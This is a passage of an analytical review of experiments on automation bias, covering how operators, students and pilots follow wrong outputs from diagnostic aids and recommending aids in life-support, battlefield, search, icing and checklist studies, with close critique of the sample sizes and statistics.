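| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 28.3 seconds |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 (50%) | 28.5 seconds |
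| Diagnosis and execution after consent | 5 of 14 (35.7%) | 20.9 seconds |

The differences in errors were not statistically significant. In the manual group, 13 of the 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly, so most of the 18 students who got it wrong with an aid would probably have got it right without one.

As in Skitka's task, the aided group still did better on a simple count. Across the 19 faults, the aided students got roughly 98% right and the manual students 91%. This count treats every fault as equally serious, but on a real spacecraft one confident misdiagnosis could easily matter more than several slow or clumsy repairs.

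With 14 students per group, the experiment was large enough to show that a wrong diagnosis misleads people (18 of 42 aided students made errors, compared with one of 14 unaided students), but much too small to show that the three aids are equally misleading. Six students made errors with the diagnosis alone, so at least 12 of 14 would have had to make errors with the recommendation added for the difference to be significant on a standard exact test. A 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding the recommendation runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points in the error rate to a rise of about 39. Even if the recommendation raised the error rate by half, which would be a serious problem for a designer, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

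We might also expect similar rates even if recommendations can be dangerous, because all three aids gave the same wrong diagnosis. The mistake therefore began at the front end in every group. The recommended actions followed from the diagnosis, and students could have found the error from the same readings whichever aid they had. Students who believed the diagnosis would have known the correct response to it from training, so the list of actions probably saved them some effort in remembering it but added little that could mislead them.

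This makes the experiment a reasonable test of whether a recommendation adds to the persuasiveness of the diagnosis it rests on. Any such effect was too small to detect in groups of this size. The experiment did not test a bare command, or an aid that diagnoses the fault correctly but recommends the wrong repair. According to the main argument against back-end aids, these two cases should cause the most trouble.

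The experiment has nothing to say about omission errors from a silent aid, because the alarm sounded for every fault.

### How much the operators checked

Each fault in AutoCAMS has known symptoms, so researchers can define how much checking is enough. Manzey and colleagues worked out beforehand which readings an operator would need to confirm each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, and those of medium complexity required three or four. The most complex faults required two readings and two interventions, in which the operator changed something in the system and observed the effect.

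Manzey and colleagues used the click logs to calculate the share of necessary checks that each student completed before ordering the first repair. They also calculated a looser score that included useful but nonessential readings, and measured the time from the alarm to each student's first repair order.

With all three aids, students opened fewer of the useful readings as the experiment went on, but they kept opening nearly all of the necessary ones (93.5% on average). Manzey and colleagues describe the change as an optimisation. Complacency seems too harsh a word for it, since someone who has learned which readings are necessary can skip the others without losing anything.

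Users of the executing aid accepted diagnoses faster, but some of the time they saved may have come from using the mouse less. They only had to confirm the plan, while the others had to find the right repair in a menu.

The click logs are better evidence, and they show a narrower effect. For faults of low and medium complexity, users of the executing aid completed as many of the necessary checks as everyone else. They completed fewer only for the most complex faults, where most of them opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions. Manzey and colleagues point out that these students never had to operate the controls after ordering a repair, and suggest that the habit of not using them carried over to their checking. Another possible explanation is that interventions were the slowest checks and only this group could finish the whole job sooner by skipping them.

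Skipping checks did not visibly lead to more commission errors, since users of the executing aid made the fewest. But each student received only one wrong diagnosis, so this is a weak test.

Checking often failed to help. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading at this point than before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. A count of clicks therefore gives only an upper limit on how much an operator has checked. An airline or plant that audited only whether its staff opened the right page would have passed most of the people who made the error.

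### Why Lorenz found more checking with an executing aid

The earlier experiment in which operators checked more with a veto aid, reported in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002), used essentially the same task. It also tested a recommending aid and a computerised fault-finding guide. The support failed completely in a tenth of the trials. In those trials, fault identification slowed more among users of the recommending aid than among users of the veto aid, which surprised Lorenz and colleagues.

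Their explanation is that the executing aid took over recovery, leaving operators free to examine the fault. Records of which information the operators looked at support this. If it is right, an executing aid can keep people better informed than one that leaves them busy carrying out its advice.

The explanation is plausible, but users do not have to use the freed time for checking. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, users of the executing aid also had less to do, but the improvement was in their speed and their punctuality with the carbon dioxide records. The different consent rules may explain this, since users benefited from clicking quickly only with the later aid. Manzey and colleagues also mention strong practice effects in the earlier experiment, which make its results harder to interpret.

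The two experiments also used different failures. In Lorenz's trials, support disappeared altogether, leaving operators no wrong diagnosis to accept, so the trials measured return-to-manual performance. An operator could do well on them and still follow a false diagnosis. The results therefore conflict on checking but not on commission errors, which only the later experiment measured.

Between them, they offer some support for the prediction that people check an executing aid less when quick approval saves them time.

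### Learning from an aid's failures

Manzey and colleagues' second experiment tested whether people become more careful after seeing the aid go wrong. All 88 participants used the executing aid, so the experiment does not compare stages. *Misuse of automation*, a conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the same experiment, reports that participants first had to pass a 45-minute test of manual fault-finding and were instructed always to cross-check the aid.

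Half of the participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The researchers told participants to expect five half-hour blocks, to keep them from guessing when the session would end.

Nine of the 44 participants who had not seen the aid fail before followed its final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail once. In the longer sessions, participants who had experienced the early failure also opened more of the necessary readings (97%, against 92% for those who had not). Their stated trust dropped sharply after the failure and recovered gradually as the aid kept being right, but they kept checking. Stated trust would therefore have been a misleading measure of how carefully they were using the aid.

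Contrary to the researchers' expectation, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead more participants to follow a wrong one. Among those who had never seen a failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after 20. This counts against the idea that a couple of hours of reliable service is enough to reduce vigilance. The groups were small and the longest session lasted about two hours, so the result is weak evidence about operators who have used an aid for years.

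The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 people who accepted it, six had not opened everything they needed. Four had opened it all but could not correctly report what they had seen. One knew of all the contrary evidence but followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

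Three of the four who misreported the evidence said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the false diagnosis implied. It was much too low. This fits the idea that they looked at the gauge without taking the reading in. They might instead have read it correctly and then reconstructed the memory to match the diagnosis, although they had very little time to forget.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested a different kind of failure. Their aid raised the alarm, gave a diagnosis and recommended actions, which the operator carried out. During training, it failed to report two of ten faults for one group of engineering students. These students wrote down every fault they found, and the experimenter afterwards told them how they had done so that they would know about the misses. Another group trained with an aid that never failed, and learned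 only that failures were possible. In the test after training, the aid missed two faults and finally gave one wrong diagnosis.

At the first missed fault, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures made an omission error, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. At the second, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group seems to have learned from a single miss during the test what they had not learned from the warning. Only 23 students provided data, so the percentages are rough, but the gap at the first miss is too large to dismiss as chance.

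The students who had experienced misses also looked at the system more often in quiet periods, with 19 clicks a minute against 14. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other group, and the two groups were about equally likely to accept the wrong one. Bahner and colleagues report that an earlier study from the same laboratory found the opposite pattern. After false diagnoses in training, people checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look around more in quiet periods.

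People therefore seem to learn which function of an aid to distrust. For operators to guard against both errors, training has to include missed alarms as well as wrong diagnoses. Students also need to find out that a failure has happened. In AutoCAMS, a wrong repair leaves a red light on. Skitka's students apparently got feedback only during practice, so they might have followed a wrong directive or missed an event the aid failed to report without ever learning of the mistake. This could be why they kept making these errors despite a dozen failures of the aid in one session.

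Bahner and colleagues also conclude that omission and commission errors are independent, since students who made one were no more likely to make the other. The effects of training support this, but the comparison between individuals is weak evidence because the study had so few people. In Skitka's larger group, both errors were more common among students who felt they could hand responsibility to the aid. People may well have a general tendency to rely on an aid and still learn from experience to stop relying on one part of it.

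Commission error rates vary widely across these life-support studies. In Bahner and colleagues' test, 74% of students followed the wrong diagnosis. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, half did so with a similar recommending aid. With the executing aid, the rate was 36% in the first experiment and 20% in the second among people who had not seen it fail. All participants were engineering students at the same institute and used versions of the same simulation. The rates differed more between experiments than between the three aids in the one experiment that compared them. Comparing a front-end aid from one study with a back-end aid from another would therefore mostly measure differences in training and procedure.

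## Laboratory command tasks

A command task takes seconds, so each participant can do it hundreds of times and receive dozens of wrong outputs, whereas participants in the life-support experiments each received only one or two wrong diagnoses. Participants choose a target, or decide whether to fire, with help from a front-end aid that gives information or a back-end aid that recommends a choice. In most of these experiments, wrong recommendations lowered accuracy more than wrong information did. This is the main laboratory evidence that back-end aids are riskier, but its strength depends on what the experimenters counted as a wrong output and on which part of the task was hard.

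### Deciding whether to fire on an aircraft

In William Crocoll and Bruce Coury's 1990 air-defence experiment, 32 participants identified aircraft and decided whether to fire on them. Scott Galster and Raja Parasuraman describe the procedure in a paper for the *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (Vincenzi, 2004). Over three sessions, participants learned to identify ten friendly and ten hostile aircraft, to recognise unknown types, and to apply two rules of engagement. Under the "tight" rule they could fire only on hostile aircraft, while under the "free" rule they could also fire on unknown ones. In the fourth session, one group worked without an aid, and the other three had an aid that gave the aircraft's status, a recommendation, or both.

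The aids were right on 192 of the 200 trials. Participants were faster with any of the three aids than without one, with no significant difference in speed between the aids, and every group made the correct decision more than 96% of the time overall. On the eight trials where the aid was wrong, participants chose correctly 95% of the time with the status alone, 86% with both outputs and 80% with the recommendation alone. A 15-point gap on 4% of trials changes overall accuracy by only 0.6 points, so a designer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed it.

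Crocoll and Coury suggested that participants who had only a recommendation followed it blindly. This seems too strong, since these participants made the right decision on four out of five trials when the recommendation was wrong. The error counts are also small. If the groups were equal in size, each faced 64 wrong outputs, and the status group made about three errors, the group with both outputs about nine, and the recommendation group about 13. Two participants who followed most of the wrong recommendations could account for nearly all of the difference between the status and recommendation groups.

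The rules of engagement may also have protected the status group, because some wrong labels still lead to the right decision. Under the free rule, the right decision is to fire whether an aircraft is hostile or unknown, so confusing the two is harmless. Under the tight rule, confusing friendly and unknown aircraft is harmless, because the right decision for both is to hold fire. Under either rule, two of the six possible mislabellings do not change the decision. A wrong recommendation to fire or hold fire, if followed, always causes an error. Unless Crocoll and Coury used only wrong labels that would change the decision, their status aid had fewer chances to cause an error.

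This comparison assumes that the recommendation was about firing, as Galster and Parasuraman's account implies. If the recommendation was about the aircraft's identity, both aids arguably belong to the front end.

### The battlefield engagement task

Ericka Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested the same idea in 2007 with a more realistic task, in which 18 participants matched enemy targets with friendly units on a map. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues later used the task and described its rules in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012). Each map shows three enemy units, six friendly artillery units, three friendly battalions and a headquarters. Only artillery can engage the enemy, and only within 20 kilometres. The participant has ten seconds to choose, from 18 possible pairings, the artillery unit and enemy unit that are closest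 together. If there is a tie, the participant has to choose the unit nearest to headquarters.

In Rovira and colleagues' 2007 experiment, the front-end aid was the unranked list of pairings, and the three recommending aids were the ranked list, the top three and the single best choice. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

When the aids were right, they made participants more accurate. The recommending aids helped more than the list did, and the one that gave a single best choice helped most. Correct recommendations also led to significantly faster decisions, which matters because the aid is meant to shorten the time between detecting a target and engaging it.

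When the aids were 80% reliable overall, accuracy fell sharply on wrong outputs with all three recommending aids but not with the list. At 60% reliability, wrong outputs hurt performance with both kinds of aid. Galster and Parasuraman also describe a 2002 report on the task, in which participants did worse with wrong recommendations than with no aid.

Two related experiments found much the same pattern. In 2003, McGarry, Rovira and Parasuraman had participants do the battlefield task for either 10 or 30 minutes, to see whether imperfect aids add to stress. In both versions, wrong outputs reduced accuracy more with recommending aids than with front-end aids. They also slowed decisions more, but only in the 30-minute version. Participants reported more stress in the longer sessions with an aid. So the harm from a wrong recommendation does not seem to fade as people get used to the aid, at least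 within half an hour.

In the other experiment, by Rovira, Zinni and Parasuraman in 2002, participants did several tasks at once. Wrong outputs again did more harm when the aid supported the decision than when it supported information analysis. They also did more harm when the aid was more reliable.

### Why rare errors can cost more

An aid that is usually right gives people little reason to check it. A participant who accepts every recommendation will do quite well and save effort if the aid is right 80% of the time, but if it is right only 60% of the time, they will be wrong on two trials in five and will probably start looking at the map. Each error can therefore do more harm when the aid is more reliable, because fewer people are ready to catch it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this one of the paradoxes of decision automation.

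Despite the paradox, a more reliable aid can do less harm overall, even though each of its errors does more. In an invented example, a wrong recommendation lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points when the aid is right 80% of the time, and by 10 points when it is right 60% of the time. In 100 decisions, the more reliable aid is wrong 20 times and causes three extra mistakes, while the less reliable aid is wrong 40 times and causes four. A designer should worry about the paradox mainly when a single mistake could be catastrophic, or when the errors are likely to come in the situations that matter most.

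The paradox also seems to apply to front-end aids. *Automated decision aids* reports an experiment in which people looked for conflicts between aircraft, with help from an aid that was right either 75% or 95% of the time. The aid's advice was a front-end output because whether two aircraft are in conflict is a judgment about the situation. Correct advice made participants more accurate than without an aid, and wrong advice led to more errors. Both effects were larger with the more reliable aid. Participants who made the right choice despite wrong advice took longer than on matching trials without an aid, which suggests that overriding the advice took some effort.

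The experimenters also fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for each answer until there is enough to choose one. In this model, advice could serve directly as evidence or change how the person treated the evidence from the display. Advice from the less reliable aid mainly changed how participants treated the display evidence. Low reliability therefore seems to change how people use advice as well as how often they follow it.

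At 80% reliability, the front-end aid did better than the recommending aids, even though all the aids were equally reliable. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute the difference to the list keeping the raw data in view and leaving the participant to put a value on each option.

The point about raw data is plausible, but the point about values fits this task poorly. The rules in the 2012 version already determine what makes one pairing better than another, so participants do not have to weigh anything. With a list of distances, they only have to find the shortest. The recommending aid does this search for them, but it hides no judgment about what matters. If the list protected participants, it was probably because reading through the distances gave them a chance to compare some of them with the map.

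It is harder to explain why the list reduced accuracy at 60% reliability but not at 80%. If people check an unreliable aid more, they should cope better with its errors. Checking a list may take too long, however. A participant who knows that two lists in five are faulty, but not which ones, has to estimate distances on the map and choose a pairing within ten seconds. Distrust could then reduce accuracy even if the participant never accepts a false distance. A recommendation is less of a burden because the participant can ignore it and do the task by eye.

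The change may also be partly due to chance. Finding a significant drop in performance at 60% reliability but not at 80% does not show that the drop was larger at 60%. The experimenters would have to compare the two drops directly to show that.

### Is a faulty list as misleading as a faulty choice?

When decision support recommends the wrong pairing as the best choice, any participant who follows it makes an error. An error in a list of distances may not matter. If the list gives the wrong distance for two units on opposite sides of the map, a participant looking for the shortest distance will probably never use that number. The list misleads participants only if the error makes the right pairing look worse than another one. An experiment that compares wrong recommendations with wrong lists may therefore be comparing a serious fault with a trivial one.

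The two intermediate aids have a similar ambiguity. A ranked list, or a list of the top three pairings, could put the wrong pairing first and the right one just below it, where participants could still find it. In the 2007 experiment, accuracy fell sharply with all three recommending aids, so if the right pairing was often still on the screen, participants must have been taking the top one without reading further.

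In *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, Leidheiser (2016) used a version of the task in which both aids had the same kind of fault. The map had three friendly and three enemy units to match, which made nine possible pairings. The front-end aid listed all nine with their distances, ordered by enemy unit. The recommending aid listed only the three closest pairings, shortest distance first. On four of every 20 trials, the aid's table gave inaccurate distances. Participants could still see the true positions on the map, and Leidheiser had told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

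Forty students and 42 older adults, whose average age was 70, each used both aids. The students had ten seconds for each trial and the older adults had 20. They also had to watch for a particular radio call sign and click a button when it appeared.

| Participants | Aid | Correct when the aid was right | Correct when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | All nine pairings | 63% | 40% |
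| Students | Three closest pairings | 80% | 44% |
| Older adults | All nine pairings | 62% | 39% |
| Older adults | Three closest pairings | 73% | 44% |

Among the students, a wrong output lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points with the list and by 36 with the recommendations. The difference between the aids was significant for the two age groups together, and Leidheiser took it as a sign of greater complacency with the recommending aid. But participants were slightly, though not significantly, more accurate with wrong recommendations than with a wrong list. The drop was larger with the recommending aid because participants did much better with it when it was right.

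Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Textor (2020), another thesis on the subject, describes a higher degree of automation as bringing greater benefits when it is reliable and much worse consequences when it is not. The name covers two different claims. The first is that performance drops further when a highly automated aid is wrong instead of right than it does with a less automated aid. The second is that people given wrong advice by a highly automated aid perform worse than people whose less automated aid is wrong. Leidheiser's results support only the first claim, but the second matters more to a designer choosing between the two aids. On these figures, people did better with the recommending aid on the 80% of trials where it was right and no worse on the rest.

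However, Leidheiser's experiment does not decisively test the argument against back-end aids. The recommendations came with the distances that justified them, so the students did not have to infer the reasons from a command alone. The list was also very hard to use in the time available. The students chose wrongly on more than a third of the trials where every distance in it was correct, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

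The decision times suggest that participants often failed to notice the faults. With either aid, they took about as long to decide when it was wrong as when it was right. Someone who noticed a conflict between the table and the map would usually need extra time to resolve it. But some participants may have noticed a conflict and guessed instead of resolving it, so the times don't show how many people missed it.

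### How much weight the small samples can bear

Eighteen participants is a small sample for an experiment with four aids and two levels of reliability. The design partly makes up for this because, according to Galster and Parasuraman, the 2002 version tested the same people at both levels, so each participant could serve as their own comparison. Even so, a comparison within 18 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the individual differences, which is a fairly large effect. The sharp losses with wrong recommendations are unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment could have missed a moderate loss from wrong lists at 80% reliability.

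When the same people do every condition, they can also carry expectations from one condition to the next. A participant who has just worked with an aid that was wrong on 40% of trials may be suspicious of a better one. Having half of the participants do the conditions in the opposite order should prevent these expectations from favouring either aid on average, but they can still make the effect of reliability look smaller than it would be for people who had used only one aid.

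The 2012 experiment by Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues had 100 participants, so it gives a better idea of how much a wrong recommendation harms performance, but it did not include a front-end aid. Participants did 50 trials unaided, then 50 with an aid that always gave the right pairing, and then 200 with an aid that was right 80% of the time. They could click a button to see the distances any recommendation was based on.

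The researchers selected two groups of 50 from a pool of 795 people. The groups had different variants of a gene that affects dopamine in the brain. Both chose correctly on about 91% of trials when the aid was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 75.4% in one group, about seven points below its unaided accuracy of 82.5%, and to 86.5% in the other, slightly above its unaided accuracy of 83.9%. The unaided trials always came first, so some of the later accuracy may have come from practice.

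The genetic explanation needs more evidence. Parasuraman and de Visser's team call for a replication in larger samples, and note that associations between another dopamine gene and working memory have proved weak and inconsistent. But even if the gene plays no role, people clearly differ in how far a wrong recommendation misleads them. A sample of 18 could easily include too many people of one type, and the average loss would then be a poor guide to what other operators would do.

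The clicks also show that people quickly stop checking. Participants had learned before the aided trials that the aid was "highly but not perfectly reliable", but they almost never asked for the distances during the 50 trials in which it was always right. Once the aid began to make mistakes, the group that coped better checked wrong recommendations more than twice as often as the other group, but both groups checked correct ones at about the same low rate.

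The screen did not show which recommendations were wrong, so participants who checked selectively must have noticed something odd on the map before they clicked. Checking was partly a result of suspicion, so requiring everyone to press the button might not make the weaker group perform as well as the stronger one.

### When wrong information does more harm

Galster and colleagues found a different pattern in three experiments on visual search. Participants had two and a half seconds to say whether a target was present among other symbols. A front-end aid cued the target's location, and a recommending aid, similar to Crocoll and Coury's, gave a cue about the decision.

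The first experiment tested only the location cue, with 10 or 20 distractors on the display. A wrong cue made participants slower to find the right answer and more likely to run out of time, but it lowered their accuracy only when there were 20 distractors. They may have looked where the cue pointed, found nothing there and then searched the rest of the display. With only 10 distractors, they would still have had time to finish.

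The second experiment added the decision cue and displays with up to 30 distractors. Compared with unaided performance, both cues raised accuracy when they were right and lowered it when they were wrong. The difference in accuracy between right and wrong cues was larger for the location cue, the reverse of the battlefield task result.

In the third experiment, different groups worked with cues that were right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. The location cue improved overall accuracy at all three levels. The decision cue improved it only at 90%, made little difference at 70%, and at 50% made participants less accurate than they were with no cue. Participants were also faster when the location cue was more reliable, but the decision cue hardly changed their speed. So although a wrong location cue may do more harm than a wrong decision cue on the trials where it occurs, the location cue is still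 the better aid overall.

These results are compatible. A correct location cue saves most of the search because the participant can confirm it with one glance, but a wrong one wastes part of a very short time limit. A decision cue doesn't show where to look, so a participant who wants to check it has to do the whole search anyway. It saves little time unless the participant accepts it unchecked, which is sensible only if the cue is almost always right.

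Galster and Parasuraman suggest that the harm from a wrong aid depends on which stage of the task is demanding. An aid that takes over the hard part of a task can help a lot when it is right, but it can also do a lot of damage when it is wrong. In the search task, almost all the work is perceptual, and the decision is obvious once the participant finds the target. In the battlefield task, participants can see all the units immediately but have to compare many options. They also had ten seconds, compared with two and a half in the search task. Galster and Parasuraman cite a proposal by Wickens and Carswell that processing becomes slower and more complex the more times people have to transform raw data before using them.

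This explanation is more convincing than a general rule that errors become more harmful at the step from analysis to action selection. It accounts for Leidheiser's results fairly well, since finding the shortest of nine distances was the hard part and the recommending aid did it for the participant. But Galster and Parasuraman proposed it after seeing the results, and the tasks differed in several ways. To test it, an experimenter could keep the aids and time limit the same and first make the search harder, then the choice. If the explanation is right, the location cue should be the more harmful aid when the search is harder, and the decision cue when the choice is harder.

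Many of the errors in the search task may not have been commission errors. A participant who looked in the wrong place and ran out of time did not necessarily accept the aid's answer. The true target was on the display throughout, but two and a half seconds may have been too short for it to count as available evidence.

### Adding context to a recommendation

A designer can provide both information and a recommendation. In Crocoll and Coury's experiment, adding the status to the recommendation seems to have closed about six points of the 15-point gap between the recommendation group and the status group, though this estimate is rough because there were so few errors. If the status was also wrong, it would have supported the bad recommendation, and accurate status information might have helped much more.

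In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, a 2014 experiment by Rovira and colleagues, seventeen participants had to assign surveillance assets to new tasks at short notice and replan the assets' routes. They worked without an aid, with an aid that recommended a plan, or with one that also showed the state of factors affecting how far they could rely on the recommendation. The aids were right 80% of the time, and the workload was either low or high. The researchers measured how much surveillance coverage participants achieved and how long they took to replan.

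Correct recommendations significantly improved coverage compared with working unaided. Wrong ones reduced performance, but showing the context recovered part of the loss.

Besides the reasons for the plan, the context included information about when the algorithm was likely to fail. Such information gives the operator a specific reason to doubt the algorithm, as the loan officer in the earlier example had from knowing about the AI's missing data. It also tells people when checking is worthwhile, so they do not have to check every recommendation equally. An explanation of the reasons alone can make a bad recommendation more persuasive if it leaves out the same fact that the algorithm overlooked.

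This partial recovery supports the prediction that bare commands are worse than recommendations with reasons. It is weaker evidence that a front-end aid would have been better still, because the experiment did not test context without a recommendation. With 17 participants, the experiment was also too small to estimate precisely how much of the loss remained.

### Errors that command tasks leave out

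Command tasks mostly measure commission errors, some only indirectly. If the only options are to fire or hold fire, a participant who makes a mistake after a wrong recommendation has done what the aid advised. With 18 possible pairings, however, a participant can reject the aid's choice and still pick another wrong one, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish this from following the aid. In the 2012 experiment, participants made mistakes on about 17% of trials without any aid, so mistakes after a bad recommendation can't all be attributed to following it. A better measure would compare how often people chose the exact pairing that the aid wrongly recommended with how often they chose the same pairing unaided.

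These tasks provide hardly any evidence about omission errors. Each new map or aircraft signals that a decision is due, and the aid gives an output every time, so participants never have to notice a problem without a prompt from the aid. Participants in Leidheiser's experiment could miss a radio call sign, but no aid monitored the radio for it, so a miss would have shown only that they were busy. The search task comes closer to testing for omission errors, because participants could overlook a target away from the cued location, but they still knew that a target might be present and had to search for it on every trial.

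The battlefield task could measure omissions with a small change. An experimenter could omit a dangerous enemy unit from both the front-end aid's list and the recommending aid's assessment, while keeping it visible on the map. Participants who relied on the list might overlook the unit, and would then seem much less protected from the aid's error than they do when the list only contains a wrong distance.

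## Simulator studies with pilots and control-room operators

In most of the laboratory experiments, participants learned the task just for the study. Professionals might do better because they know what normal readings look like and how serious a mistake would be, or worse because they have used similar aids for years and have rarely seen one fail. In realistic simulators, pilots have made both omission and commission errors. In an icing experiment that compared a front-end aid with a recommending aid, wrong output did more harm with the recommending aid. In an experiment with nuclear operators, more automation did not have the harmful effect that theory predicts, but the experiment did not measure how operators responded to wrong output.

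### In-flight icing

Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall, and the two stalls need nearly opposite responses. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power. In a tailplane stall the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull back and retract the flaps. If an aid misidentifies the type of stall, a pilot who follows it can make the stall worse.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two aids for this problem with 27 pilots. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, describe the set-up in more detail. Their team, which included Sarter, was developing the icing system. The pilots all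 flew commercially and were randomly assigned to the three groups. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time.

The simulator moved, so the pilots could feel the effects of the ice. A wing close to stalling shakes the airframe, while a tailplane close to stalling shakes the control column. A pilot who knew the difference could tell when the display identified the wrong surface. Manzey and colleagues report that the harm from wrong output came mainly from pilots following the aid even though these sensations contradicted it.

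Pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. Those with an aid stalled 18% of the time when it was right and 89% when it was wrong. At 70% reliability, these rates average out to about 39%, so on this measure the pilots would have been safer without an aid. The aids would have had to be right about 83% of the time to match the 30% stall rate of pilots without one. This estimate assumes that the wrong outputs came on approaches that were otherwise as difficult as the rest, and that pilots would check a more reliable aid just as much. If they checked it less, it would have to be right more often.

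The 89% combines the two displays. If both groups contributed equally to it, the stall rate with a wrong status display was at least 78%, because the rate with a wrong command display cannot have been above 100%. The command display can therefore have added at most 22 percentage points to the stall rate. So the front-end aid gave these pilots very little protection. When it was wrong, they stalled more than two and a half times as often as pilots who had no aid.

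Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information harmed performance more with the command display than with the status display, and Manzey and colleagues describe this interaction as significant. In Leidheiser's version of the battlefield task, the bigger drop with recommendations came from better performance when they were right. That can't fully explain Sarter and Schroeder's result, because Bragg and colleagues say that the status display led to fewer errors when the information was wrong.

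The difference between the two displays is a little surprising, because each kind of icing has a standard response, and a pilot who believes a wrong diagnosis already knows what to do about it. The difference may arise because checking a command requires the pilot to reason backward from the response to the stall. A pilot who reads that the tailplane has iced up can expect the control column to shake and may notice that it doesn't. If the display instead says to pull back, the pilot must first work out which stall calls for that response.

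This explanation works only if the command display showed no diagnosis. Bragg and colleagues describe it that way, but Manzey and colleagues describe a display that gave both the icing condition and the response. Bragg and colleagues are probably right, because Sarter took part in their work. If they are wrong, the experiment is stronger evidence against aids that recommend a response, because the recommendation did extra harm even when pilots could see the diagnosis.

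It is also unclear how many of the pilots' mistakes were strictly commission errors, which require that contrary evidence was available. Sarter's group sent a survey about icing to 6,407 regional airline pilots and received 386 replies. Of the pilots who replied, 93% said they mainly detected ice by sight, although pilots cannot always see the tailplane, especially at night. Few mentioned other signs, such as a loss of airspeed or a need for more power, and the replies showed gaps and misconceptions in their knowledge of icing. A pilot who doesn't know what a shaking control column means can feel it and still have no evidence that the display is wrong.

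Only 6% of the pilots replied to the survey, so it may not represent regional pilots well. But its findings fit those of the experiment, in which wrong information did more harm when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Professional pilots are experts at flying, but they may have little experience of the rare event an aid is meant to help with.

Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields, including medicine and process control, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for urgent problems such as a stall, where they accept the risk of some wrong actions because a command saves time. This exception is hard to accept when the aid is wrong 30% of the time, because a fast response to the wrong stall is worse than no help. It makes more sense when the aid is nearly always right and the pilot has only seconds to act.

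Their interface design also included a continuously updated indication of the icing system's reliability. Like the contextual information in Rovira and colleagues' 2014 experiment, this would give the pilot a reason to doubt some outputs more than others.

### Electronic checklists and the wrong engine

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared two electronic checklists with a paper one in a simulated flight that involved an engine shutdown. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down an engine that was not on fire. With this checklist, 75% followed the advice despite contrary indications in the cockpit, while 25% made the same error with the paper checklist.

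These percentages probably represent very few crews. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, describe what appears to be the same simulation, in which 12 crews from one airline flew a four-leg trip using one of three similar types of checklist. If four crews used each type, three shut down the wrong engine with the automated checklist and one with the paper checklist. Given four errors among eight crews, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. The study shows that professional crews can make this error, but it is poor evidence of how much the automated checklist contributed.

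All three checklists in the study listed actions for the crew to take, so all three were back-end aids, and the study does not compare them with a front-end aid. They differed in how much the crew had to do to confirm each step. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge every completed item, while the other sensed completed items and marked them automatically. The second version therefore also gave the crew information about the aircraft, which they could read without looking at the aircraft's own instruments.

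Mosier, Palmer and Degani concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on its description of the system's state. They had the same worry about crews who carry out the steps from memory. In both cases, the crew can finish the procedure without stopping to check the system's actual state. A designer could build such a check into a back-end aid, for example by having the crew read out an engine's temperature before shutting it down.

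Automating a checklist may also affect how well pilots can check each other. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, studied airline crews using different versions of an electronic checklist in a NASA simulator and found that the cockpit's design affected how pilots interacted with the aircraft and with each other. Segal argues that much cockpit communication is non-verbal, because each pilot can see what the other is doing. If a checklist completes a step silently, the second pilot may lose a chance to notice that the step was wrong.

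One incident report that Segal collected shows how a crew can catch a mistake. During a take-off, the first officer adjusted the stabiliser, which set off a warning horn. The captain did not know about the adjustment, misunderstood the horn and began to abort the take-off. The other two crew members knew what had caused the warning and that the aircraft was already going too fast to stop, so they told him to continue.

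The members of this crew had been attending to different things, whereas Skitka's student pairs watched the same screen and did no better than students working alone. However, pilots submitted these reports voluntarily, so one successful correction does not show how often crews fail to correct an error.

### Missed problems and false memories

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, had pilots of computerised "glass cockpit" aircraft fly simulated flights in which relying on the automation alone would lead them to miss a problem (an omission error) or act on a false one (a commission error). Jovchevski and colleagues report that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

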